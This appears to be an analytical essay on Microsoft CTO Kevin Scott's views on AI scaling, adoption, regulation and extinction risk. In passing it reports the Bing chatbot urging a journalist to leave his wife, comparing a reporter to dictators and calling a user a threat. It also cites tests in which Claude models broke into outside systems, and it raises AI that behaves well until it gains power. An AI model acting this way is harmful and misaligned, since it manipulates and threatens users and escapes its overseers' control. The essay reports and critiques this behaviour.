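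Microsoft has a clear financial interest in scaling, because much of its spending on OpenAI would have been hard to justify if scaling had stalled in 2024. It committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). GeekWire reported that a Microsoft executive testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres, would be more than $100 billion by June 2026.

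Scott told Sequoia "I have all kinds of bias" when discussing how many frontier models the world needs, and said somebody else should ask that question. Microsoft gains if start-ups rent access to OpenAI's models instead of training their own. Scott has the same conflict of interest over his claim about scaling, but he did not extend the admission to it. He could still be right, and he had put his reputation behind the OpenAI deal when, he said, a number of people disagreed with him. The performance of later models is a better test of the claim than his interests are.

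### The benchmark record since

Later results are strong evidence that AI had not levelled out in 2024. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026) that frontier models scored under 1 per cent when the test launched. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

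The Remote Labor Index is closer to Scott's concern with useful work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). That rise, in about a year, is what Scott meant by tasks moving from impossible to merely hard.

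In May 2024, Scott told Stratechery that he had bet several people that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before a mathematician did. He expected the computer to need human help. AI helped prove it in November 2026.

None of this shows whether larger training runs were the cause. In 2024 Scott described a mechanism in which a company builds a bigger supercomputer and trains a bigger, better model on it. Two days after his Goldman Sachs talk, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported in "Learning to Reason with LLMs" (September 2024) that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and with more time to think when answering. Developers can use both methods without making the model larger.

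The benchmark results mix all of these. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so changing the setup added almost 30 points without a new training run. Anthropic obtained its Remote Labor Index score with the model set to high effort, which uses more compute at inference. Better training methods of the kind Magic described also raise scores at any given model size.

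The record since 2024 supports Scott's claim well if he means that using more compute on AI, in one way or another, keeps producing more capable systems. He left room for this reading, since he told Thompson that synthetic data was especially valuable for reinforcement learning. Testing the narrower claim, that the gains come from ever larger training runs, would require comparing models that differ in size but have the same later training and the same amount of computation for answering. Outsiders cannot easily make this comparison for the leading systems because, as Magic notes, the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not openly available.

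## How Scott combines optimism with acknowledged risk

Scott does not seem to have explained in one place how he reconciles signing a warning about human extinction with continuing to build AI, but he has made most of an argument in interviews and talks since 2022. He says that engineers can fix AI's faults, that going without AI would have serious downsides too, and that cautious products and sensible regulation can limit the damage in the meantime. He developed these ideas with ordinary failures in mind, and they address those much better than they address a catastrophe.

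### Repairable faults and the cost of not using AI

Scott told Sequoia Capital in July 2024 that most engineers are "short term pessimists, long term optimists". He said they come to work and get frustrated that everything is broken, but keep going because they believe they can fix all the problems and that the result will be worth the effort. He had applied the same thinking to AI in a May 2022 Tech Brew interview, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott thinks AI should be regulated*, where he repeated his 2020 comparison with software bugs and spoke of limiting the "blast radius" of harms that a company had not foreseen.

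Scott puts up with the faults for the sake of abundance, the idea he had introduced in his 2020 book. By 2024 he was making a stronger claim for it, telling Sequoia that technology is the only thing that has "reliably ever turned zero-sum to non-zero-sum in human history". He overlooks trade and better government, which have also made whole societies richer. He conceded that the gains from technology don't spread evenly by themselves, but he wanted society to have them first.

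His main example is his mother, who was 74 and lived in rural Virginia. She had suffered for 26 years from Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid overactive. Doctors had irradiated the gland, so she depended on replacement hormones. When her doctor changed the dose, she became seriously ill and went to the emergency room six times in a few weeks. On the first visit she had heart symptoms, and the staff apparently had not read about the thyroid condition in her chart, so they did not order the hormone test she needed. Scott eventually got her an appointment with a specialist 400 miles away. He said he had tried the case on GPT-4 and that, given her symptoms and medical record, the model would have recommended the test and then a look at her dosage.

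Scott already knew the answer when he ran this check, and one case cannot show how often GPT-4 would mislead a doctor. But he is right that delay can harm people too. He did not blame the hospital, which had an ageing population to treat and too few young doctors. He pointed out that many older women like her have nobody to step in for them as he did. He said people who develop and deploy AI should always remember "the cost of not deploying the good". The only specific complaint he weighed against this was that a model had said something hurtful, which he called noise. Almost any medical benefit would outweigh hurt feelings, so the comparison doesn't help with more serious dangers.

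Scott extended the argument from hospitals to whole countries at Cisco's AI Summit on 3 February 2026. A friend who runs a leading educational institution in Japan had told him the country would never again have as many high school graduates as that year. Other countries are following, and fewer workers will have to look after more old people. According to a transcript of the session, *Systems & AI* (2026), Scott said "thank god AI has come along when it has". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he called AI a "biological necessity", but the phrase is not in the transcript.

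He also said the optimistic future was probably the more likely one because it was "the necessary thing that has to happen". An ageing society may badly need AI to go well, but that doesn't make a good outcome more likely.

When Scott turned to the interviewer's other request, for a future in which AI goes wrong, the interviewer suggested, "The Terminator happens." Scott agreed that there were many such scenarios, but he feared that people would use AI to distract themselves when they could be solving important problems. He said his teenage children used it for biomedical engineering projects half the time and spent the other half making pictures of green llamas with a friend's face pasted on. Scott had signed the extinction statement nearly three years earlier, but he answered a direct invitation to talk about catastrophe with a joke about wasted computing power.

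### Assistance, replacement and regulation

Scott told Sequoia that Microsoft chose the name Copilot to make its developers think about how to help a person doing mental work. He wanted technology that was "assistive, not substitutive". He also preferred narrow uses, because a rough frontier model is easier to turn into a useful tool for one kind of work. A general assistant is much harder to trust with precise actions, particularly when the user has to answer for its mistakes.

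Scott said Microsoft would therefore rather wait until a product was very good, because people who see a lot of errors conclude that it doesn't work and avoid it for a long time. The policy is cautious, but it is as much about adoption as safety. A company that follows it would hold back an assistant that keeps booking the wrong flight, but might release one that almost always works well and very rarely does something terrible.

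Scott's view on jobs has changed little since his book. In Capgemini's *Turning scarcity into abundance*, an interview from about 2025, he again argued against replacing workers just to save money, and said companies should reinvest any savings in their staff. He expected markets to notice this eventually. He also thought AI would probably never be good at some things, and that people would continue to prefer dealing with other people.

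His own employer is now an awkward example. Scripps News' *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, about 27 per cent of its staff, while spending heavily on AI. The offer is not evidence that AI can do these people's jobs, but a company under pressure to pay for data centres may cut staff even if all its products are assistive, and Scott's distinction does not protect workers from that.

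Scott's clearest statement on regulation is in the 2022 interview with Tech Brew, where he said of outside regulation of AI, "I think there should be." He praised the European Commission's draft AI law for "some super-thoughtful elements", without naming them, and said that several groups of stakeholders should help decide which benefits to encourage and which harms to minimise. His main advice was to write laws about the "what" and stay flexible about the "how", because detailed technical rules would be out of date before they took effect. For example, a law could set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic system and let its makers decide how to meet it. Scott did not ask for licences, limits on model size or a pause.

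### A cancelled release and the Bing chatbot

Tech Brew also asked Scott what would justify stopping an AI project. He described a language model from Microsoft's Turing family that the company had planned to release openly, including its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Scott had pushed hard for this because he wanted outside researchers to study the model and help find its harms. An internal review then flagged problems, such as bias and disinformation, that Microsoft would not have known how to control after release. The company cancelled the release and instead gave selected research institutions controlled access.

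This is good evidence that the review could overrule a senior executive. However, the company stopped only the release. The model was a forerunner of a larger one Microsoft had announced by the time of the interview, so we cannot tell from this example what would make Scott stop development.

Microsoft handled Bing's chatbot differently. It announced the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. About a week later, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. In an interview with Next Big Idea Club, he recalled that about halfway through, it wrote that its secret was that its name was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him. He said it also told him to leave his wife. Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023) quoted his verdict that the AI in Bing was "not ready for human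 contact".

Scott spoke to Roose that Wednesday. He called Roose's conversation with Bing "part of the learning process" before a wider release and said he was glad it was happening in the open, according to *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), The Irish Times' reprint of Roose's column. He said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". In a separate interview with The Verge, he called the exchange an "outlier", according to a 2023 TIME profile of him.

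Other testers' experiences make "outlier" misleading. The chatbot compared the technology reporter Matt O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, an NPR report published by WHYY, found that many testers, including NPR staff, had had strange exchanges. The chatbot called Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden rules, a potential threat and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Ben Thompson of Stratechery could not reproduce such exchanges by entering the same prompts. Roose's conversation may have been unusual among all Bing chats, but the hostility was a recurring fault and hard to test for.

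According to TIME, Scott immediately had the system changed so that it could no longer have conversations like Roose's. But in May he was still working on ways to stop users from provoking erratic answers. Still, the episode largely fit his argument. Testers noticed the fault within days and made it public. The chatbot could upset people but could not do much else, and it ran on Microsoft's computers, so the company could change it for everyone at once. Microsoft could not have done that with the Turing model after people had downloaded it.

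Scott also had a formal role in supervising this kind of work. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* reported in May 2023 that he and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, oversaw the company's Responsible AI Council, citing an announcement by Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. The role gave reviewers a powerful technical ally, but it meant that the main architect of the OpenAI partnership helped oversee the checks on its products. It is unclear whether Scott still has this role.

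### The June 2026 talk

On 1 June 2026, the evening before Nadella's keynote at the Build conference, Scott spoke to about 150 developers, founders and journalists in a San Francisco bar. He discussed the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed so far. Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* summarises the talk as five distinctions. A fuller transcript, *5 Ways We're Confusing AI Capability and AI Reality* (2026), includes more of his examples and differs in meaning from the summary at one point.

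Scott began by saying that for several years models had been able to do more than people used them for, a gap he calls the capability overhang. Even coding tools, where AI was furthest ahead, had spread more slowly than he hoped among Microsoft's roughly 100,000 developers. He said it might be controversial in Silicon Valley to doubt that better technology always leads to fast adoption.

He then distinguished progress in areas with fast feedback from progress everywhere. Sam Altman had once called him to say that GPT could write code that worked 35 per cent of the time. Coding models improved quickly from there because a computer can check whether a program compiles and passes its tests, and the results can go back into training. A model can also propose experiments in particle physics, but running each one requires skilled labour and expensive, overbooked equipment. Scott did not expect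 fast progress there without further breakthroughs, such as accurate simulators that could produce training data.

Scott's third distinction was between how fast software can be built and how fast organisations can change. He could build a prototype quickly when nothing constrained him, but a bank or hospital has to satisfy regulators and has old systems that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) cannot reach. Speeding up one step often just exposes the next slow one. People are also slow to change, and Scott included himself, a "grumpy old man" who often refuses to try new ways of working.

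To show that activity doesn't always produce value, Scott described a flight from Japan on which he built an app for sending memes to his children. He made about 65 sets of code changes and enjoyed it, but he called the result "valueless" apart from his own enjoyment. He said developers should therefore pay close attention to whether their work solves a real problem for anyone.

Scott's final distinction, between autonomy and trust, is the most relevant to safety. In the transcript, he calls autonomy a pipe dream for the "tons and tons of things from a regulatory perspective" that will always need human oversight. His claim sounds like a prediction about all AI in Microsoft's summary, where he says that humans will always oversee these systems and so calls autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream". He adds in the transcript that nobody will give software fully autonomous work until it is truly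 trustworthy, which implies that people may do so afterwards. Developers would have to earn that trust by building systems that work correctly and in line with users' interests and values.

Scott ended by saying that the problems he had listed "don't go away just as a function of scaling up an AI model". He saw "no silver bullet", only a lot of technical, social and organisational work. This is consistent with his claim, repeated at Cisco in February, that scaling continues, because a model can improve and still lack access to a hospital's records. But all five distinctions concern obstacles to getting value from AI. He did not discuss what a very capable system might do if its makers failed to align it with human interests. The talk seems to be his most recent substantial public statement on AI.

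### Whether the argument covers extinction

Scott's argument depends on people being able to learn from a failure and repair it, which was possible after Bing's insults but would not be after extinction. His remark that Bing's behaviour could not have been discovered in the lab further weakens his argument. If a developer finds some serious faults only after release, the public is part of the test, which is acceptable for a rude chatbot but not for a system that could kill everyone.

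The benefits of AI also don't determine how likely a disaster is. Scott's mother's illness is a good reason to want AI in emergency rooms, but it isn't evidence about whether a future system will escape control. A larger benefit can justify a larger risk, but only once someone has estimated that risk, and Scott does not seem to have done so in public.

The capability overhang is a further difficulty. By Scott's account, GPT-4 could already have helped his mother in 2024, and by 2026 models were well ahead of their uses. Existing models could therefore prevent much of the harm of not deploying AI, while the extinction statement was about future models. A person could accept everything Scott says about rural hospitals and still want to delay the next frontier model. Scott could reply that new models are cheaper and more reliable, and that some of his other hopes, such as better catalysts for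 capturing carbon, may need more capable ones. That is reasonable, but the case for those models then depends on benefits much less certain than preventing a missed blood test.

At Cisco, Scott said that AI had not become "anything other than a tool" and that its path depended on people's choices. This is a fair answer to fatalism, but it assumes that people will stay in control, which many who warn about extinction doubt. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests, which is a reason to be less confident that human oversight will continue.

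Scott has already made some of the best replies available to him to concerns about extinction, though he was not addressing extinction when he made them. He defended staged release in 2022, when he talked about limiting the blast radius, and again in relation to Bing. Releasing a system to a few people first reduces risk if early failures are small versions of later ones, but it does not help if the system behaves well until it has more power, or does its damage while its developer is still testing it.

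Scott made the case for narrow uses in 2024. An assistant that only drafts letters has few ways to cause a disaster. But the model underneath it is general, and by 2026 he was enthusiastic about coding agents with far more freedom. He told the Cisco audience that code review had become a bottleneck and that Microsoft's most ambitious teams were limited by how much attention they could give to managing their agents. If expert programmers are already struggling to keep up, human oversight may become a formality while laws still require it.

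Slow adoption could also give society time to find faults before AI runs anything vital. Scott has described the delays in detail, but he treats them as obstacles to overcome and has not offered them as a safeguard. The delays would help least in software, where he says progress is fastest. AI companies write software themselves, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt a new model before using it to build its successor.

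That leaves regulation, which Scott supported in 2022 and assumed in June 2026 when he said that some work would always need human oversight. Governments have been slow to provide it. In October 2026 Smith was still complaining that milk was more regulated than AI, as Leong reported. Scott also prefers rules about outcomes, which are hard to apply to extinction because a regulator could not punish a company afterward. Suleyman has since proposed a stricter principle than any Scott has offered. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he said, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). To enforce that, someone would have to inspect how a company trains and tests a model before it is finished, so the law would have to cover methods as well as outcomes.
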